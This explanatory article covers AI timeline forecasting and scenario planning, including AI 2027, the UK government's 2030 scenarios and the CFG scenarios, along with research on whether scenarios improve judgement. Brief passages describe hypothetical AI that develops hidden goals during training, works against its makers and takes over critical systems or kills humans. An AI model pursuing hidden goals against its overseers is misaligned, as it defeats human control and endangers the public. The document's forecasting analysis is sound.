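# Scenario planning for AI timelines, and how to revise forecasts when events move faster than expected

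## Point forecasts, probability distributions and scenarios

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated milestone, such as doing all of a software company's coding or matching human experts at every kind of mental work. Governments, companies and researchers use these forecasts to decide how soon to prepare, but the forecasts differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed them for the research organisation RAND. Prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing power put their central estimates in the 2030s, the most recent large survey of AI researchers gave 2047, and some leaders of AI companies expected the milestone within one to four years.

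Planners who don't have a known date can either spread their belief over the possible years, which gives a probability distribution, or write a scenario, an internally consistent account of how the future could unfold. A scenario is not in itself a claim that the future will go that way, but when the AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, much of the press treated it as a prediction.

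### Milestones and measures

A timeline means little unless it specifies the milestone. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. Sarma and colleagues add that the wording of the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

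The most common term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is also among the vaguest. It means roughly human-level AI across most kinds of work. In *Broad Timelines*, Forethought's March 2026 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see the cloud clearly from below and plan for it, but once they are in the mist they cannot agree on when they entered it. Ord prefers to forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

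The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, uses a sequence of narrower milestones in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model of AI progress.

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI for which a leading company would sooner give up its human software engineers than its AI coding tools |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI that can fully automate AI research and development and so makes all human researchers obsolete; it chooses research directions and experiments as well as the top human researcher |
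| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | AI whose lead over the company's top human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

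The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) bases its test for AC on a choice that a real employer could face, so outsiders might be able to tell when AI has passed it. The group's earlier work used a slightly stronger milestone, the "superhuman coder". When its members give a date for AGI, they usually mean TED-AI.

Forecasters also need measures of current AI capabilities. The evaluation organisation METR estimates an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes at a stated success rate. A two-hour horizon at 50% means that the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability score. The AI company Anthropic uses a version of the index called AECI. Forecasters still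 have to judge which score on these measures would amount to an Automated Coder. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that it is unclear what time horizon would be enough, and that perhaps no finite horizon would be.

### Why one date is a poor summary

A point forecast is a prediction of a single date or number. It is easy to remember and repeat, but it leaves out how probable the forecaster thinks that outcome is. Ord quotes two statements by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In January 2025 Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later he described something similar as coming "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". The years are nearly the same, but "most likely" and "possibly" could mean very different probabilities. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting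 AGI by early 2027?* raises the same problem with the company's official prediction. Some of its wording, such as "we expect", suggests a probability above 50%, but it is unclear whether Anthropic meant that.

A probability distribution removes this ambiguity by assigning a probability to each year. Its mode is the most likely year, and its median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. An 80% interval runs from the date by which that chance is 10% to the date by which it is 90%, which leaves a 20% chance that the true date falls outside the interval.

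AI timelines are asymmetrical, so a single date in the middle is more misleading than it would be for a symmetrical distribution, where the mode and median coincide. Ord's main example is the forecast for TED-AI by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project and has a reputation for expecting AGI early. Forethought reports that the mode was 2028, though Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and that the median was 2030. The 80% interval ran from 2027, three years before the median, to some point after 2050, more than 20 years after it. This right skew is expected for an event that has not happened yet, because it cannot arrive in the past but obstacles could delay it for decades.

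Ord also divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms. The current term gets 28% of the probability, the next 35%, the one after that 13%, and everything later 24%. A planner who considered only the most likely term would ignore nearly two thirds of the probability. Reporting only the median would also mislead. In early 2026 the median was four years away, which most listeners would take to mean three to five years, but Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to arrival within one year and another 10% to a wait of more than 25 years. An average doesn't help either, because a forecaster who gives any probability to "never" has no finite average date to report.

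Ord suspects that many disagreements about timelines come from people quoting different parts of similar distributions. One person says AI could transform the world within a few years, and another replies that 10 or 20 years is more likely than two or three. Both claims are consistent with Ord's own distribution for transformative AI, which had a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. In July 2026 he told Robert Wiblin that his median was still 2038 and that he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

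Ord also thinks that everyone should hold a distribution about this broad, because well-informed people disagree so much. A forecaster with a narrow one must assume that equally capable colleagues are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, and Ord thinks there is seldom good reason to assume that. The argument has less force against a forecaster who has studied the colleagues' reasons and found a particular mistake. Even so, the forecasters Ord cites as most confident of an early or a late date hold wide distributions themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves had the same skewed shape and overlapped a good deal.

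### What a scenario adds

Even a careful probability distribution over dates doesn't describe what the world would look like when the milestone arrives, who would control the AI, or what anyone could still do about it. Planners use scenarios to work through those questions and prepare. Sarma and colleagues point out that military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. They recommend that governments treat AGI forecasts the same way, by asking whether the event is plausible, serious and hard to deal with unprepared.

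A point forecast is a single number, while a scenario is a sequence of events, with or without dates, in which each step helps explain the next. Writing out the sequence exposes gaps in the forecaster's reasoning. Someone can forecast AGI in 2030 without considering whether a government would intervene first, but they have to decide that to write the scenario.

A point forecast fails if the event hasn't happened by the predicted date, or if it happens long before then. A single outcome can seldom refute a probability distribution, so the fair test is how much probability the forecaster gave to what happened, preferably over many forecasts. A scenario can get most of its details wrong and still be useful if it led people to prepare for something that mattered. It fails if its steps contradict each other, or if planners concentrated on it and overlooked a more important possibility.

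This last danger is why planners usually write several contrasting scenarios, called a scenario set, and test a plan against all of them. Planners who want numbers give each scenario a scenario weight, the probability that it happens or, more realistically, that it turns out to be the closest match to events. If a fast, a middle and a slow scenario have weights of 25%, 40% and 20%, the remaining 15% is the catch-all, the weight for futures outside the set. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome assuming one scenario holds, for example a 60% chance of a new licensing law if the fast scenario holds.

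A signpost is an observable event that planners choose in advance to help tell the scenarios apart. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of news is under one scenario than under another. If a test result had a 60% chance of occurring in the fast scenario and 20% in the slow one, the ratio is 3. For a scenario with dates, the pace ratio is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario described. If the scenario placed an event 12 months after publication and it took 16, the pace ratio is 12/16, or 0.75.

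### From RAND to Shell

Scenario planning began with the study of nuclear war, where analysts had almost no past cases to extrapolate from. In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, a young defence analyst at RAND, started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, according to strategy+business. He later influenced American nuclear strategy and became a public figure in the 1960s and 1970s. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* credits him with helping to establish the study of the future as a planning tool for governments and organisations.

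The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought the method into business. *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova, 2023) traces this to a long-term planning activity that Shell set up in 1965, based on Kahn's method. The economist Pierre Wack developed the method at Shell with Ted Newland, and according to *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001) spent 12 years trying to write scenarios that would change how Shell's managers thought. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) reports his argument that forecasters usually assume tomorrow will resemble today, so their forecasts do well in quiet times and fail at the major shifts, when a company needs them most. The oil crisis of 1973 was such a shift, and Shell's apparent foresight made the method famous. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history of the Shell scenarios from the first exercise in 1967, argues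 that Shell also used them to answer criticism from OPEC, the organisation of oil exporters, and from the Club of Rome, a group that warned of limits to economic growth.

### Detail, probability and plausibility

Kahn's and Wack's scenarios were stories, and stories need detail. Every detail lowers the probability that the whole account comes true. If a scenario has steps A₁ to Aₙ, the probability that all of them happen is

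P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given all the earlier steps).

If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The probability falls below 50% at the seventh step, and with 20 steps it is 12%. Less certain details lower the probability far more. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote AI 2027, gave an example in an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). The team had to state what goals the story's AI would end up with, and it thought the goals it chose had a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Adding a detail with a 15% chance would reduce the ten-step story's probability from 35% to about 5%.

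The formula uses conditional probabilities. In a well-made scenario one step makes the next more likely, so the later factors can be close to 1 even when the events would be doubtful on their own. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss the scenario by multiplying the stand-alone probabilities of ten connected events. A tiny probability for the exact text does not count against the general outline either, because whatever happens will include many details that nobody would have thought likely, as AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out to Lifland. So a scenario's weight usually refers to the probability that it will be the closest match to what happens, not that it will come true word for word.

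People tend to judge a detailed scenario more likely than a broader one that includes it. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, outspoken and concerned with social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. They named this error the conjunction fallacy, and found it among professional forecasters too. One group of forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break, and gave a higher figure.

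The extra detail supplies a cause, which makes the event easier to imagine. "An American company fully automates its coding in 2027" may strike a reader as doubtful. "China steals a company's best model, the company speeds up in response, and it fully automates its coding in 2027" may seem more convincing, though it cannot be more probable. Lifland gave a similar effect as a reason for writing AI 2027, saying that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" to people than an abstract argument does. That helps get people to take a possibility seriously, but it does not help them judge how likely the possibility is.

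A second distortion concerns timing. A writer who tries to be realistic by choosing the most likely development at every step usually produces a story that is too smooth and too quick. Suppose a story has five consecutive steps, and each independently has a 60% chance of lasting 6 months and a 40% chance of lasting 18. If the writer always picks the likelier duration, the story ends after 30 months. That is the most probable single path, but its probability is only 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The median for the whole sequence is 54 months, because typically two of the five steps take 18 months.

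Surprises drop out of the story in the same way. Lifland imagined an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who picks the more likely outcome each month will never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. Lifland's team tried to allow for this, but he now thinks it should have included more strange events, even if that gave critics something specific to mock.

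### AI 2027 and its readers

AI 2027 had all these features, and a year in its title. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote it, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the decisions of companies and governments. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents speed up its research. In 2027 China steals one of its models, and the agents take over the company's coding, then its research, and become superintelligent by the end of the year. Warning signs suggest that the AI is working against its makers, and a small committee must decide whether to slow down. In the "race" ending the company carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to a safer design in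 time. Lifland recalled that the team wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were.

The team's probabilities were more cautious than the story. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the work began and had moved to 2028 by publication. Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's January 2026 post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They kept 2027 in the story because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, the most likely single year, and because moving the whole plot would have taken a lot of work. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers might treat the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of events going that fast or faster.

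The AI Futures Project was also less confident about later parts of the story. It warned on the site that its forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, and that AI progress through 2027 could plausibly go about five times slower or faster. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes April 2027, when the fictional company has just built a superhuman coder, as the last point that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. The ending was less certain still. Many of the team put the chance that an AI with the wrong goals would kill all humans at about 50%, and Lifland puts it lower. Combined with Alexander's one in five for the speed, this gives the race ending at most about a 10% chance of happening on schedule, without counting the uncertainty about whether the AI would have the wrong goals.

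Little of this reached the public. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times column, at least called the work a "forecast scenario" and warned that a dramatic story can miss duller outcomes. The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* said a new forecast predicted superintelligence on the horizon. The New York Times podcast Interesting Times introduced Kokotajlo as a man whose forecast suggested "some kind of machine god" by 2027. After publishing a new model, the AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian and others had mistakenly compared the old mode with a new median, which made the change of view look larger than it was. Going from a mode of 2027 to a median of 2030 looks like a three-year delay, but Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two years.

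Critics blamed the title, and Lifland partly agrees. He told AXRP that the name contributed more than the team had anticipated to people fixing on the date, and that some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the median view. The caveats were there from the first day. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* quotes the first footnote on the front page, which stated that the team's median date was "somewhat longer" and that the scenario showed "something like our mode". But a footnote does little to correct the impression a title gives, and in November 2025 the team added a plainer explanation to the introduction.

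The press had grounds for its reading. The introduction to AI 2027 called the scenario a "best guess" and gave its goal as "predictive accuracy". Kokotajlo told the New York Times that the team predicted AIs would "continue to improve" until they were better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". A Shell planner would not have described a scenario in those terms. AI 2027 was a forecast in the form of a scenario, and the team asked readers to judge it as a forecast without taking its date as the expected one. That request is coherent, but readers need to know the difference between a mode and a median to follow it, and few newspaper readers do.

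Ord expects that if 2027 ends without superintelligence, many people will conclude that the whole scenario was wrong, because most people treat a named year as a deadline. When the team compared events with its scenario in August 2026, it found them moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the speed described.

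## How a set of AI scenarios is built and what it is used for

AI 2027 follows one course of events and forks only near the end. A government choosing a policy needs a wider range of scenarios, because the policy also has to work if AI progress is slow, or if it is fast and the AI turns out to be safe. So the scenarios in a set should differ in the factors most likely to make a plan succeed or fail.

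The research group Convergence Analysis argues for using scenarios in AI governance because forecasting is weak. It cites disagreement among AI experts and the record of forecasters. By one analysis, forecasters on the website Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress. In another tournament, on threats to human survival, people with strong forecasting records argued with subject experts for months, and the two groups' estimates of the risk from AI still did not converge. Forecasters like to start from how often similar things have happened before, but advanced AI has no obvious precedents. A strategy that works in several futures depends less on any one forecast. Few strategies work in all of them, though, so planners still need to know which futures are more likely. Convergence Analysis recommends scenarios partly to find the questions worth forecasting.

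The simplest sets of scenarios vary one thing. The economist Anton Korinek used three scenarios for AGI: business as usual, arrival in about 20 years, and arrival in about five. Anthropic used three for how hard it will be to make AI safe. Combining the two sets gives nine scenarios, which is useful because the better arrival date can depend on how hard safety is. For example, a planner who would otherwise prefer AGI in 20 years might prefer it in five if AI is easy to make safe.

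The number of possible combinations grows quickly as factors are added. Hua and Belfield, who studied European competition law under different AI futures, chose five factors, which produced 486 combinations. They assessed each factor separately, which misses interactions between them. Kilian and colleagues chose 14 factors, which produced more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer to find four clusters in the answers, so their scenarios are only as good as the experts' forecasts.

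### From 32 combinations to five stories

The UK government's approach sits between these extremes. In 2023, its Government Office for Science worked with more than 70 experts to build a first set of five scenarios for 2030. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the same office, describes that process and presents an updated set.

The team began with critical uncertainties, factors that will strongly affect the future of AI but that nobody can predict with confidence. An important but predictable factor belongs in every scenario, so it can't distinguish one from another. The team settled on five uncertainties: AI's capability; its ownership, access and constraints; its safety; the level and distribution of its use; and geopolitics.

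The team then set two extremes for each uncertainty, based on what was plausible by 2030 rather than the limits of what is imaginable. In the 2026 version, even the lowest capability score means AI substantially better than the systems of mid-2026, and the highest security score still allows for some malicious use.

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. To narrow these down, the team checked whether each pair of outcomes could exist in the same world. This is a form of general morphological analysis, and it saves work because one impossible pair eliminates every combination that contains it, which here means up to eight of the 32. Thirteen combinations remained. The experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a full narrative for each. The vote was not about probability, so a scenario's inclusion is not evidence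 that it is likely, and the office declines to estimate likelihoods.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) lists the usual tests of a good set of scenarios. Each scenario should be plausible, consistent, relevant to the decision and challenging to planners' expectations, and the scenarios should differ in structure rather than being variations on one base case. The pairwise check covers plausibility and consistency, while the vote mainly covers variety and relevance. Both depend on the judgement of whoever takes part. Abdelwahed and colleagues also complain that a workshop has time for only a few factors and that organisers can't repeat it whenever conditions change.

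Their alternative is a program that works out every outcome reachable within a fixed number of events. In one trial, it started from the state of six countries in January 2021, with a limit of five events, and produced eight scenarios. Five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war in at least one scenario, and three of those five had actually gone to war by January 2026. This is promising, but the researchers wrote the program's rules after the wars had started. In a second trial, the program found the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

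### The UK scenarios of June 2026

The updated set keeps the framework, but its evidence and narratives have been rewritten to reflect three years of AI progress. It adds labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty, because how widely employers use AI is a separate question from whether it replaces their staff. The narratives assume no new intervention by the UK government, so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes.

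The five scenarios fall into three groups according to how capable AI becomes by 2030. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks. If it continues at the current rate, AI matches most people at most of them. If it takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The table gives the scores from the narratives' headings, on a scale from 1 to 5. A few of the published charts show slightly different scores.

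| Scenario | Progress | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

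In Slow Burn, the AI market slumps in 2028, after which shortages of computing power and good data slow progress. AI writes nearly all software but still needs people to check its work and set its goals. Many organisations give it little freedom to act, and most jobs change but survive.

Open Frontier has the same slowdown in capability, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, nearly catch up with the best private ones. Businesses get cheap AI, and so do criminals and hostile states, whose attacks generally outpace the defences. Chinese systems become the standard choice outside the United States and Europe.

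In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote office worker does, but laws, habits and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Unemployment stays stable and real wages rise. Serious accidents earlier in the decade have led allied countries to agree on safety standards, though nobody can be sure that everyone complies.

AI is equally capable in the Transformation Economy scenario, but companies use it to replace people. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Two American companies supply AI to nearly everyone, and much of the profit therefore leaves the UK. Lower consumer spending cancels most of the expected growth.

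The Take-Off scenario begins in 2029, when AI that improves itself surpasses human experts. The American government controls access to the best systems and races against China. The leading AI has developed hidden goals during training, and it already runs critical systems by the time anyone might notice.

Readers can learn the most from the set by comparing scenarios within a group. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have identical capability scores, but the first is an economic boom and the second brings recession-level unemployment. Even an accurate forecast of when AI will match office workers would not show which one to expect.

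Only one scenario has the highest capability score, and it also has the lowest security score. A department therefore cannot use the set to test its plans against AI that is both very capable and well controlled, or easily separate the effects of capability from those of security. The Government Office for Science also points out that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used, although law, cost or public distrust could keep use low even if the technology is excellent.

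### Ten endings, or one

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a similar method between August 2024 and April 2025. It started with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of each other, including whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, whether a reliable method of controlling very capable AI exists, and whether the United States, the EU and China join a binding safety agreement. Treating each factor as a yes-or-no question gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The staff discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised them with the help of 20 experts, excluding people who worked directly in the industry.

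CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. They differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or many compete. In Plateau, AI reaches technical limits and settles into narrow uses. In Big AI, a few companies control capable AI agents. Diplomacy is about a major accident and attempts at international control, Arms Race is about rivalry between the United States and China, and Takeoff is about AI that rapidly improves itself.

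CFG made significant judgment calls when it filtered the combinations. It excluded every combination in which the United States and China race for supremacy in AI without AI first automating much of its own research, because it doubted that governments would otherwise make AI a national security priority. The UK's Open Frontier scenario, with slow progress and high tension between an American and a Chinese bloc, is close to what CFG excluded. CFG also left out scenarios in which powerful open-weight models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale, which it considered plausible but less useful for policymakers to think about. Readers who don't know this could mistake the omission for a finding about open models.

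The paired endings show well how much can depend on one event. In Plateau, a fictional company bets on a final training run in 2027 with five times more computing power than any public model has used. People in early 2027 cannot tell which ending will follow. In one, the run brings only modest gains, investment collapses, and society gets a few calm years to adapt to the AI it has. In the other, the run succeeds, and a competitor soon releases an open-weight model of similar ability. Outsiders strip away that model's safeguards by December, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

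A single-path scenario such as AI 2027 goes further in this direction. It shows how each event causes the next, and readers can later compare its dates with what happened. Kokotajlo wrote an earlier one in 2021, *What 2026 looks like*, which CFG used as a source of factors to track. The disadvantage is that a single path leaves out the alternatives. AI 2027 splits only after its company has automated its research, so it doesn't show planners what happens if that automation stalls.

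The UK set has roughly the opposite strengths. Its narratives mostly describe the world of 2030 and contain few earlier dates, so they are useful for testing whether a policy would work in that world but much less useful for deciding when to act. CFG's year-by-year stories fall in between, but its ten endings take much longer to work through than the UK set's five. None of the three is fully independent of the others. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among CFG's 20 experts, and CFG's estimates of future computing power use AI 2027's projections as a ceiling, so the rapid takeoffs in both works should not count as two separate opinions.

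### One policy in five futures

The Government Office for Science wants departments to use its scenarios for stress-testing, asking how a policy would perform in each one. For example, the health service might plan to have an American company's AI handle appointments, records and the first assessment of patients by 2030. It would sign a ten-year contract and lay off half its clerical staff.

In Slow Burn, the AI still needs frequent human help, and public opposition keeps it out of some hospitals. The health service has dismissed staff it needs, and competition between suppliers has left its contract overpriced. In Open Frontier, the AI is no better, and a cheap open-weight model would do most of the work. The greater problem is that a cyberattack on the shared system could stop appointments across the country.

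The plan does best in Augmented Growth, where AI has improved public services and most patients trust it, but hospitals still compete for scarce computing power, and staff who have come to rely on AI struggle when it fails. The technology also works well in Transformation Economy, but the health service depends on one of two dominant suppliers, and keeping access may depend on relations with Washington. Many people like the dismissed clerks already cannot find work, so welfare costs offset some of the savings.

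The plan becomes dangerous in the Take-Off scenario, where Britain gets limited access to the best systems several months after the American government does. If a leading system with hidden goals eventually runs the health service's records and appointments, the plan will have helped give it control over a service people can't do without.

Shortening the contract would help in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but in Transformation Economy a long contract could protect the health service against price rises by two companies with little competition. A contract that the health service can leave early but the supplier cannot would work in all four of the less extreme futures. It would be less useful in Take-Off, where a foreign government decides who gets access. Comparing the five results leads to a better contract than planning for any one of them would.

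Contingency planning prepares for the failures that a policy can't avoid. For example, the health service could keep enough trained staff and usable records to run appointments without AI for several weeks. It would need them after an attack in Open Frontier, during an ordinary breakdown in Augmented Growth, and if it had to disconnect the system in Take-Off. Sarma and colleagues argue from experience that preparing for the more inconvenient scenarios often produces tools useful in easier ones. But spare staff cost money every year, and in Augmented Growth the health service might seldom need them.

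Planners look for signposts, or early signs of which scenario is unfolding. A shrinking gap between open-weight and private models would point towards Open Frontier, while a lag of around 18 months would fit Transformation Economy. Planners could also watch how many companies can train the best models and whether the United States restricts foreign access. Hospital managers could track how often staff overrule the AI, which happens less and less in Transformation Economy.

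The scenarios can also cast doubt on an unquestioned assumption. The health service's plan is based on the assumption that better AI means better care, but the plan does the most harm in the scenario with the most capable AI.

The office suggests two further exercises. In backcasting, officials choose the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In a shock test, they ask what happens if a trusted policy fails, a trend stops, or something unexpected occurs, such as universal support for industry safety standards.

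The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios for its own work. It interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector, and used their answers to refine its account of what each scenario would mean for patients, staff and carers. It kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off because it assumed that AI would become highly capable. It reasoned that health policy should address how the country would use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. Using only these three saved effort and focused attention on the largest changes, but the department could not use the exercise to identify plans that would fail if AI arrived late or disappointed, as the imaginary plan above does in Slow Burn.

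### Does it improve judgement?

Companies took up scenario planning long before researchers tested it. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using it. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) searched the literature for experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement. They found three, the earliest from 1993, and all three used students as participants.

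The earliest study, *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993), tested whether scenarios make people less overconfident. Business students estimated quantities that mattered to a strategic question of their choice, such as a company's market share, and gave a range around each estimate. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. Schoemaker ran two experiments on these ranges and two more on whether people's beliefs were consistent with each other. He suggested that scenarios work because one bias, the conjunction fallacy, counteracts overconfidence and leads people to take seriously futures they would otherwise have ruled out.

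The experiment behind this explanation had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges simply because they were answering a second time. Kuhn and Sniezek included a control group in 1996 and found the opposite effect. Their psychology students forecast things like world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades, and those who had read scenarios were more confident than those who had not. The business students in the first experiment knew more about their subject, which may also explain some of the difference.

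Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same options as gains instead of losses. In their experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced the bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated their own decisions, so the second result may only mean that they felt better about them.

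Phadnis and colleagues tested whether any of this applied to experienced people making real choices. They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, which were deciding on roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners. Each participant gave an opinion on the proposed investments before seeing any scenario, studied one scenario in a group, and then heard how the same investments had fared in the other scenarios.

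The experts' overall confidence hardly changed, so these workshops provide no evidence that scenarios cure overconfidence. At a seaport, where the experts assessed 15 investments, their average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after it, even though 70% of the individual judgements had changed. A workshop at a state transport department, with 16 investments, had much the same result.

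The experts did change which investments they favoured. After studying a single scenario at the seaport, they altered 71% of their judgements. Among the changed judgements, 63% of those about investments the group considered useful in that scenario became more favourable, and 69% of those about investments it considered wasteful became less favourable. The test is slightly circular, because the same experts decided what counted as useful. Still, it suggests that spending a day with one scenario makes people favour whatever suits that scenario, which is a reason to be careful with single-path stories. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements.

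The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether scenarios make people keep their options open. Twenty-seven experts chose the least flexible strategy, committing money to specific projects, in 65% of their recommendations before the workshop and 50% afterwards. Support for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12% to 23%. The statistical test treated all 351 recommendations as independent although each expert supplied 13, so the result is less certain than it looks. None of the workshops had a control group, and none of the experts had to answer for the consequences of their advice.

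Laboratory experiments also suggest that scenarios make people more flexible. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) describes an experiment in which participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using a tool that presented the uncertainties either as scenarios or as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that did well across the full range of uncertainties. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players of a business simulation had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Those who had imagined several futures were better at switching, though the effect depended on how well they had been doing before. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, reports a controlled experiment in which a modified version of scenario planning made people more ready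 for surprises.

There is better evidence that scenarios lead people to prefer flexible or robust plans than that they correct bias. Abdelwahed and colleagues call the evidence on bias mixed. Neither claim is about how decisions turn out, which is what a government would most like to know. One field study linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but successful companies may have more time and money for it.

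Most other evidence from real decisions consists of stories like Shell's. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how managers at the delivery company UPS decided to invest in shops after considering a scenario of a deregulated, global market. Companies rarely publish such exercises, and many other things affect the result of a decision, so researchers struggle to isolate the scenarios' effect.

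## Giving scenarios weights and forecasting within them

The UK government's scenarios don't include probabilities. A department that uses them still has to divide a limited budget between preparing for Slow Burn and Take-Off, and any division implies a view of how likely and how serious each scenario is. Planners and forecasters disagree about whether experts should express that view in numbers.

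### The dispute over probabilities

Planners in the Shell tradition ask only that a scenario be plausible and make managers think. As Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock describe in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), these planners reason that there are too many possible futures for anyone to calculate the odds of each. A probability can also defeat the purpose of the exercise, because managers who hear that one scenario has a 60% chance may plan only for that one. This is close to the habit Wack was trying to break at Shell.

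Climate researchers also argued over whether to give scenarios probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. It called them all equally valid and assigned no probabilities. Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, objected that society has to assess how likely global warming is before it can combat it, and that if experts did not supply probabilities, the people using the scenarios would supply their own. Two months later Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, argued instead that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely.

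There are two good reasons to leave probabilities out of emissions scenarios, and both apply to AI scenarios too. First, emissions in 2100 depend on inventions, laws and population growth, and there are no similar centuries in which to count how often each path occurs. Second, emissions depend on how governments respond to the scenarios. If experts gave a high-emissions future a low probability, governments might do less to cut emissions, which would make that future more likely.

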